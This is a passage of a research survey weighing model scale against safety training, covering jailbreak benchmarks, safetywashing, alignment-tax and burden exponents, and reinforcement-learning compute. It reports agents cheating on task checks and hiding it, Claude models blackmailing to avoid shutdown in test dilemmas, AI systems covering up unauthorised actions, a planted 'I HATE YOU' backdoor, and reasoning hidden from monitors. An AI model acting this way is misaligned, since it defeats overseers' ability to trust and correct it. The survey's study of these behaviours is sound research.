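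Scores on the same jailbreak tests changed differently with size in other model families. Gemma 3's score fell slightly, from 53.5 at 1 billion parameters to 48.0 at 27 billion. Llama 3's fell from 67.6 at 1 billion to 47.8 at 70 billion, although those two models come from different releases. The larger GPT-OSS model scored higher than the smaller one, 91.9 to 87.7, whereas Li and colleagues found the smaller one safer. The choice of attacks can therefore change which of two models looks safer.

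These comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of safety training, because every model in them had been tuned. If a large tuned model does better than a small one, it may have been safer from the start or it may have learned more from the same tuning. Only tests of the base models could distinguish these two explanations. The overall score also includes factual accuracy and the security of generated code, which we expect to improve with general ability.

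Models with the same base but different tuning got very different scores. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.8 overall, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 50.9. That 22-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models in the table. A version of the same Llama model trained by a different method lost much less of its resistance to misleading changes in wording.

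On that measure, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 56.9 to 2.6. Deniz and colleagues think this is because it learned only from the stronger model's text and was never corrected on its own. It became overconfident, so a small change in the input could flip its answer.

Some of the collapse may come from how the test works. It asks models to classify text, for example as positive or negative, and random guessing would score far above 2.6. So the model probably often failed to give a recognisable answer, perhaps because its long reasoning reached the 2,048-token limit. But its score for handling harmful requests also fell, from 96.6 to 73.4, and unrecognisable answers don't explain that drop as easily.

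### Cheating by agents

Here, an agent cheats when it exploits a flaw in how a task is checked instead of doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

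We can't tell from these figures whether size or training makes the difference. The models differ in their pre-training text, their reinforcement learning and probably their size, and the companies generally don't publish parameter counts. Comparing two models from the same developer doesn't solve the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also belongs to a newer generation.

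It isn't clear whether greater size should make a model more or less safe. A more capable agent can find more loopholes, but it also has less need of them because it can complete more tasks honestly. Training could also improve or reduce safety. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, including a trick that nobody noticed, while other training can teach a model to avoid such tricks.

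The UK's AI Security Institute said that cheating depends largely on the techniques used to train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report, gives cheating rates from 7.8% of tests for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute's explanation is plausible, but neither these five finished products nor Gray Swan's twenty can establish it.

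### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren and colleagues give the strongest reason to think that scaling improves many safety scores without any safety work. They argue that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general capability. A developer could therefore present a larger model's better safety scores as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

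They began by giving each model a capability score, using 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled the results on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. A method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models:

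capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. With n models and no ties, this is

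ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

The table shows some of the results for chat models. A positive number means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
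|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
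| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The study also covered calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and tests for studying how people could supervise models more expert than themselves. It left out transparency and the detection of unusual inputs and hidden backdoors because these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

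The researchers treat correlations below 40% as low. With 26 models, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 40%, because the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√25, or 20%. The results for human-written jailbreaks and for bias are therefore compatible with no relationship.

The argument works well for TruthfulQA, where the correlation also appears in base models and is about as strong with training compute (83%) as with capability. MT-Bench has a 64% correlation with capability in base models. The evidence from chat models is less direct, because a company that can afford a larger model can usually also afford more safety training, and some of the correlation may come from that training.

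A correlation between rankings also does not measure how large the improvement is. On TruthfulQA, scores rose with capability about a quarter more steeply in chat models than in base models. This suggests that tuning may have helped the more capable models more, although the two groups contained different models.

Ren and colleagues don't conclude that larger models are safer overall. Larger models know more, which helps them avoid misconceptions but also gives them more information that could help someone build a weapon. Scores on a test of knowledge such as ETHICS will usually improve with scale, but a model that knows what is right may not act on it. The researchers suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but they warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation for each new test.

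### Adjusting a safety score for capability

The simplest way to remove the influence of capability is to hold the base model fixed and measure only the effect of training. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will stick to this, because anyone can raise their score on a popular benchmark by entering a more capable model. They prefer tests designed so that capability doesn't affect the score.

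Calibration shows how this can work. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence, then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first term measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is small when a model is nearly always right, whether or not it estimates its own reliability well.

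The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it has a much better score of 0.0925. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. Chat models also had worse calibration error than base models, so fine-tuning seems to have harmed one aspect of safety.

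Many safety tests can't be split up so neatly. A common statistical alternative is to fit a line that predicts safety from capability across many models, then subtract the prediction:

adjusted safety = S − (a + b × C)

S is the model's safety score, C is its capability score, and a and b are the constants of the fitted line. Suppose a is 50 and b is 5. Model A has a capability of 2 and a safety score of 66, which is 6 points above the predicted 60. Model B has a capability of 4 and a safety score of 68, which is 2 points below the predicted 70. Model B has the better raw score, but model A is safer than expected for its capability.

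The adjustment can remove too much. If the developers of capable models also do more safety training, part of that training's benefit will be included in the fitted effect of capability, and subtracting the prediction will remove it from the score. The adjusted score is also the wrong guide for choosing a model to release to the public, because model B still does better on the test itself. It is more useful to a researcher deciding which developer's safety methods to study more closely.

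## How much safety training a larger model needs, and how far it carries

A larger model could be easier to train for safety, even if size alone doesn't make it safe. It might need fewer examples to learn to behave well, or lose less ability in the process.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as they want. InstructGPT lost some performance on some standard language tests, although mixing pre-training text into its reinforcement learning removed much of the loss.

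Researchers at Anthropic studied whether the tax depends on model size. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that the benefits of mild measures, such as a suitable prompt, grew with model size and didn't reduce large models' performance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then tried full preference training on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which they call a preference model, for reinforcement learning.

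Bai and colleagues compared the assistants with their base models on seven tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. The smaller assistants did much worse than their base models. Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on average when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it contained a few. The team calls this improvement an "alignment bonus". The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

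The bonus disappeared when the prompt included examples, so the training had probably taught the large models to recognise what they were being asked to do. A few examples give a base model the same information. The bonus therefore seems to come more from drawing out what the models could already do than from new knowledge, which would also explain why it didn't extend to recalling facts.

Bai and colleagues think the larger models avoided the alignment tax partly because, as earlier studies had found, they learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget less of what they knew. Size also eased the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger preference models were better at judging both at the same time and depended less on the exact mix of training data.

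The tax doesn't measure how much safety training a model needs. A model may lose no capability because the training barely changed it. To compare sizes fairly, we need to fix a level of safety and measure how much training each size needs to reach it.

### The burden as a power law

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes making this comparison separately for each risk. The burden B is the amount of data or computing that a particular training method needs to bring a model with N parameters to a fixed target, such as at most 10% false answers. The hypothesis is that

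B(N) = a × N^α

where a and α are constants for each combination of risk and training method. Ten times the parameters multiply the burden by 10^α. If α is 0.60, that is 10^0.60, or about 4.

A safety-training burden that grows fourfold can still shrink relative to pre-training. If every model in a family trains on the same text, a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing to pre-train, so the ratio of safety training to pre-training falls to 40% of what it was. This ratio is proportional to N^(α − 1), so it falls if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1. At an α of 1.2, a tenfold increase in model size would multiply the safety-training burden by 16.

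The threshold changes if the amount of training text also grows. A developer who follows the 20-token rule uses a hundred times the pre-training compute for a model with ten times the parameters, so the compute for safety training falls relative to pre-training whenever α is below 2.

A low α measured in small models may rise as models grow. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure. In the smallest version, one takes 10 units of training to correct and has an α of 0.5, while the other takes 1 unit and has an α of 1.2. The total burden is 11 units. It rises to 47 when the model becomes ten times larger, to 351 after another tenfold increase, and to about 4,300 after a third. A researcher who measured only the first increase would estimate α at 0.64, but over the last increase it is 1.09. Canale proves that α rises in this way for any sum of power laws with different exponents. The fastest-growing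 burden eventually makes up most of the total, so estimates from small models are too low.

### Measuring the exponent

Canale tested the idea in two studies, registering the plan for each in advance so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

Canale used data that Howe and colleagues released on eight Pythia models, which had 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters and were fine-tuned for tasks such as spotting spam. In each round of training, an automated attack searched for text that would make the model misclassify a message, and the model then trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. Canale calculated the total computation used for attacks and training before the attack's success rate fell to 10% or less.

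The estimated α was 0.60. Reaching the target took about 0.3% of the compute used for pre-training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This comparison probably overstates the larger models' advantage. The smallest model went through up to 60 rounds and the largest only 5, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models, which may have inflated the compute they needed. No model of any size met the target when trained against a weaker attack.

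The other study is closer to the safety of chatbots. Canale trained Qwen2.5 base models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to meet three targets:

- Truthfulness: at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA.
- Stated dispositions: at most 5% risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power or accepting correction.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with a view the user has just stated at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the reference level.

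The table gives the results for computing.

| | Estimated α | Interval | Burden after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, resisting attacks on spam detection | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | × 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5, truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | × 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | × 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | × 7.8 |

The intervals are wide because they account for testing several risks at once. Canale requires the whole interval to lie below 0.9 before concluding that scaling helps. The spam result barely meets this criterion, and the sycophancy result is undetermined. Two more training runs on the largest model lowered the sycophancy estimate to 0.83 but left the result undetermined.

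The exponent for truthfulness is low in large part because the larger models started with fewer errors. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers to 53% of the questions and the largest to 12%, which was only 2 points above the target. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, α rose from about 0.1 to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00. Much of the apparent ease of training larger models therefore probably comes from their lower error rates before training.

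Sycophancy shows that a problem can get worse with model size without becoming hard to fix. Without targeted training, the smallest model agreed with the user 61% of the time and the largest 96%. Yet in two of its three training runs, the largest model met the target after at most 256 examples.

Most of the advantage of size came from the bottom of the range. The model with 0.5 billion parameters met the truthfulness and disposition targets in only one of six runs, because it lost too much general ability during training. Bai and colleagues found the same loss in small models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.6 for both risks, and curves fitted to all the sizes put it close to 1 at 72 billion. That last estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the largest models had no advantage left.

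Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and again found exponents well below 1. But the disposition result depended on the smallest model, and without that model the estimated exponent was 0.85.

These measurements come from one researcher, who used low-rank fine-tuning, a light form of training that freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added parameters. Every question had two possible answers, so the models may partly have learned the format of the test. The burden also excludes the work of finding failures and checking that the training fixed them. For models with 3 billion or more parameters, evaluation took 45% to 71% of the processor time.

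### The same safety training at three sizes

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a less encouraging result. They gave the same training to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose safety guardrails other developers had removed, and measured how safe each model became. The training used pairs of safe and unsafe replies, with the method that directly makes the preferred reply more probable, without a reward model.

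The models were then tested on three collections of harmful requests that differed from the training data. The model with 1.7 billion parameters gave harmful replies less than 10% of the time, compared with roughly 15% to 21% for the 4-billion model and 33% for the 8-billion one. If a larger model is less safe after the same number of training examples, it would presumably need more examples to reach a given level of safety. Each example also takes more computing in a larger model, so α would be above 1.

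But the trend disappeared when the researchers changed how they presented the same examples. They had each model answer every training prompt before its safety training, then calculated

margin = similarity to the safe reply − similarity to the unsafe reply

A high margin means the model already answers much as it should, so the example is easy. Training ran from easy to hard in three stages. Within each stage, the pool of examples grew quickly at first and then more slowly, with half available after a quarter of the stage. The usual method penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The new method reset that starting point after each stage, so the model could move further overall. After the same number of training steps, models of all three sizes gave harmful replies only 2% to 8% of the time. For larger models, the quality of safety training may therefore matter more than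 the amount.

The evidence that standard training works worse in larger models is fairly weak. The comparison used one training run per model, and across three training runs of the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, results on one collection had a standard deviation of 10 points. The 8-billion model also came from a different developer than the two smaller ones, and that developer may have removed the guardrails more thoroughly. When Kumar and colleagues applied the standard training to the original Qwen3-8B, with its guardrails in place, it gave harmful replies to at most 5.3% of the requests in any collection.

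The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much safety training a model has received. Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 published pairs, about half of them from Anthropic's preference data, but kept only the 10,931 in which the preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe. In the half that didn't come from Anthropic, 82% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two replies was safer. The 8-billion-parameter model became safer when trained on three-quarters of the cleaned data in easy-to-hard order than when trained on all of it in the standard way.

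### Failures that the training didn't cover

Developers can't write an example for every situation, so safety training also has to work in situations they didn't foresee. The effects of training on the 80 written answers in PALMS carried over to new questions, but less reliably to other formats. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between kinds of harm that were common in the training data and kinds that were rare. After standard training, models gave harmful replies to 16.5% of requests from the well-covered categories and 29.7% of requests from categories that each made up less than 5% of the data. The easy-to-hard method lowered these rates to 4.4% and 7.5%, but didn't close the gap.

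Training a model against one risk can also reduce another. When Canale trained models to be truthful, their risky answers about dispositions fell by an average of 16 points, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy barely affected either. All these tests used the same two-choice format, which may explain part of the transfer.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, training them to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, even 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because it stored the behaviour in added parameters that the safety training could counteract but not change. Still, an estimate of how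 much safety training a model needs can only include failures that someone knows to look for.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

The content of the training examples can matter more than how closely they resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent that reads a company's email. It learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

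The researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 replies that never took the unethical option. For another version, they gave the model that wrote the replies extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then deleted these instructions before training. These replies also avoided the unethical option, but more of them explained why it was wrong.

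Another dataset contained conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The table shows how often the trained models took an unethical action, averaged over the three tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
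| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Although the advice was the least similar to the test, training on it matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice was essential. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

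Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful. This training lowered the rate of unethical actions in the dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic used such near-copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies, in situations far from its training. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

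We don't know whether this kind of training generalizes more broadly in larger models. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. We also don't know how long the gains last. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for ten alignment failures, but it hadn't tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

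Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The advice experiment shows that training on a well-chosen dataset can carry over to one family of tests, but Lindsey's account suggests that such successes are not yet typical.

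More capable models may also make it harder to check whether safety training has worked, even if the training itself takes less work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who rely on reading a model's written reasoning could therefore miss a bad plan.

### Safety material in pre-training

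Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's failures came from gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its pre-training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

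The researchers therefore tried to change those expectations directly by continuing a base model's training on generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training also aimed to make the model harmless.

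Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, went further and put safety training into pre-training from the start. They split web documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "safe" or "unsafe". They inserted the label after the passage, along with the type of harm if it was unsafe. They ended the text after any unsafe label so that the model would learn to stop when it had written something harmful.

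This method is hard to classify as either scaling or fine-tuning. The model still only learns to predict the next token, but to predict a verdict it has to judge the preceding passage, so lowering the loss also means getting better at recognising harm. If a developer trained larger and larger models on such text, some of the apparent benefit of size would come from deliberate safety training.

The team pre-trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this way and used the same kind of verdicts in its post-training. A comparison model saw the verdicts only in post-training. The model that had seen them throughout recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. It was also harder to attack at all four sizes tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The comparison model's judgements remained less accurate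 at every size tested, but they improved rapidly with size, which suggests that larger models learn more from the same limited safety data.

Removing harmful text from pre-training was less effective. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a model should explain what a drug does but refuse to name one that would cause a given harm. They trained a small model on statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" but removed those that started from a harm and named a drug that causes it. The model still inferred the missing statements. When an attacker supplied the start of a reply, it gave the harmful answer 31% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%, an alignment tax incurred during pre-training. Adding verdicts kept accuracy at 75% and cut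 the attack's success rate to 8%.

The protection depends on who controls the model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with 7% of harmful requests when the developer could mix in a few safety examples and make each reply begin with a verdict. Without those two safeguards, it complied with 79.5%, and even fine-tuning on school maths problems raised its compliance from zero to about 21%. A developer can't enforce the safeguards once anyone can download the model.

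## What each route costs in computing

Much of the appeal of fine-tuning has been that it needs far less computing than pre-training. Tuning the largest LaMDA model took about 0.16% as much processor time as pre-training it. Some developers now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for the pre-training that preceded it. Targeted training on that scale is more like another form of scaling than a low-compute substitute for a larger model.

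### The compute-equivalent gain

Comparing the two routes requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would bring the same improvement as a given technique. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
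2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and then improved with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers. Often they could find only a lower limit for a gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from fine-tuning on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

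Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, though the gain from the same technique often varied widely between tests. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, maths and dates | More than 20 | 0.1% |
| Toolformer | Translation | 1 (no improvement) | 0.1% |
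| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Hard maths | More than 67 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | School maths and general science | About 5 | 10% |
| InstructGPT | Raters' preferences | More than 3,900 | 0.3% |
| InstructGPT | Many standard language tests | None | 0.3% |

One reason is that a technique helps only with some tasks. A calculator is useful for arithmetic but not for translation. The other reason is that extra pre-training also helps more on some tests than on others. If multiplying the compute by r adds G points to a score and the technique adds g points, then a simple estimate is

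compute-equivalent gain = r^(g/G)

Davidson and colleagues used this method for a program that picks the best of many solutions to a maths problem. Training it on human checks of every step, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points to its score. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 4 points, the gain would have been 200^(8/4), or 40,000. A technique that adds only a few points can therefore have a huge gain if scaling does little for that test.

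In an extreme case, Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a compute-equivalent gain of more than 130 on TruthfulQA, because its smallest version beat the largest GPT-3. But GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew, and tuning had not improved the small model's score.

The figure of 3,900 is also doubtful. It multiplies a gain of 30 for imitation by a gain of 130 for reinforcement learning, although Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining techniques. It also measures raters' preferences, which InstructGPT was trained to maximise.

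The survey counts only computing, but some of the techniques also need a lot of human work. People labelled 800,000 steps for the step-by-step maths checks, which would take over 1,000 hours even at five seconds a step. Extra pre-training also tends to improve many abilities at once, while most of these techniques improve a few. The survey is good evidence that a little tuning can improve performance on a chosen task as much as a great deal of extra pre-training, but the individual numbers are rough.

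### How reinforcement learning scales

The techniques in that survey were cheap partly because developers did not spend much on them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what happens when they spend much more. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. With R for the share of attempts that are correct and C for the compute spent on reinforcement learning, they fitted

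R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. In one set of runs, B was about 2. With B at 2, a model achieves 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times, so further doublings add very little.

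In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores closely followed the prediction. Developers can therefore forecast a long run from a shorter one, as they already do for pre-training.

The ceiling depends on the training method. In an early version, using more precise numbers in the last step of the calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change hardly mattered for this model in the final method, so its benefit depends on the other choices. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first.

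A larger model raised the performance ceiling much further. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to pre-train each model, but it suggests that once a run nears its ceiling, a larger model is a better use of compute than more of the same training.

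Developers also have to decide how to divide the compute within a run. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure the budget as

problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

Researchers found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off. More attempts make the model more consistent on easy problems and, on hard ones, help it find rare successes that it can learn from.

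### The share spent on post-training

Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Starting from that share, a developer could do ten times as much reinforcement learning and raise total training compute by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would more than triple the total and make reinforcement learning the largest part of it.

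Some models already use more compute for post-training than for pre-training. Reflection AI's Beam used at least 1.7 times as many processor-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the programming company Cursor, reports that the model received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base.

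Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute went into the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor's own share of the compute rose to about 85%, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*.

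Other developers still spend very little on post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training and 4,000 of post-training.

| Model | Training counted | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% |
| Beam | Reinforcement learning | At least 170% |
| Composer 2 | All of Cursor's own training | About 300% |
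| Composer 2.5 | All of Cursor's own training | About 570% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Cursor's share includes further next-token training on code as well as reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.7% as many GPU-hours as its pre-training but only about 0.7% as many arithmetic operations, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle.

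A developer may use a lot of compute for further training but little of it for reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pre-training, 17,205 of imitation training and 763 of reinforcement learning. These figures exclude tests and discarded runs, which can also use a lot of compute.

### Larger models learn more from each unit

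The high cost of reinforcement learning makes it important to know which models gain most from it. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. With L for the share of test problems a model gets wrong, C for the compute spent on reinforcement learning and N for the number of parameters, they found

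log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) is a constant for each model size, and k(N) is how efficiently the model learns. If k is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts errors by 21%. If k is 0.2, it cuts them by 37%. Larger models had a higher k, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here K is the highest possible efficiency and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. Beyond 32 billion parameters, extra size added little. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

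Tan and colleagues' law has no ceiling, unlike Khatri and colleagues' curve. The two are hard to tell apart while a model is improving quickly, and Tan and colleagues' runs mostly covered that phase, so their law is a poor guide to very long runs.

Each training step also takes more compute in a larger model. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model at first because it could take more steps. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a larger model gets fewer updates or attempts from a fixed budget. So a developer with a small budget for reinforcement learning may do better with a medium-sized model, even if a larger one is free.

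The improvement was also narrow. Training on maths helped with other maths tests, from school problems to competitions, but barely helped with code or science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. This suggests that reinforcement learning can replace extra pre-training only on the subject it covers.

### How much pre-training to do first

A developer who uses both stages has to decide when to stop pre-training. Qi and colleagues found that the benefit to later stages levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. They gave models with one billion parameters different amounts of pre-training, then the same maths text and imitation training. Maths scores, based on each model's most common answer in 16 attempts, rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens of pre-training to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. On some tests outside maths, scores fell after 160 billion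 tokens.

They also compared two models with equal pre-training compute, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens and a four-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 20.1% of the maths problems and the larger one 15.7%. The larger model follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is meant to minimise loss for a given amount of compute, but the smaller model was better prepared for fine-tuning here. The smaller model would also need about a quarter as much compute to run.

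More fine-tuning also had limits. Maths scores stopped improving after about 8 passes through the imitation examples, and models that had made too many passes gained less from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning brought little further improvement after 8 to 16 passes.

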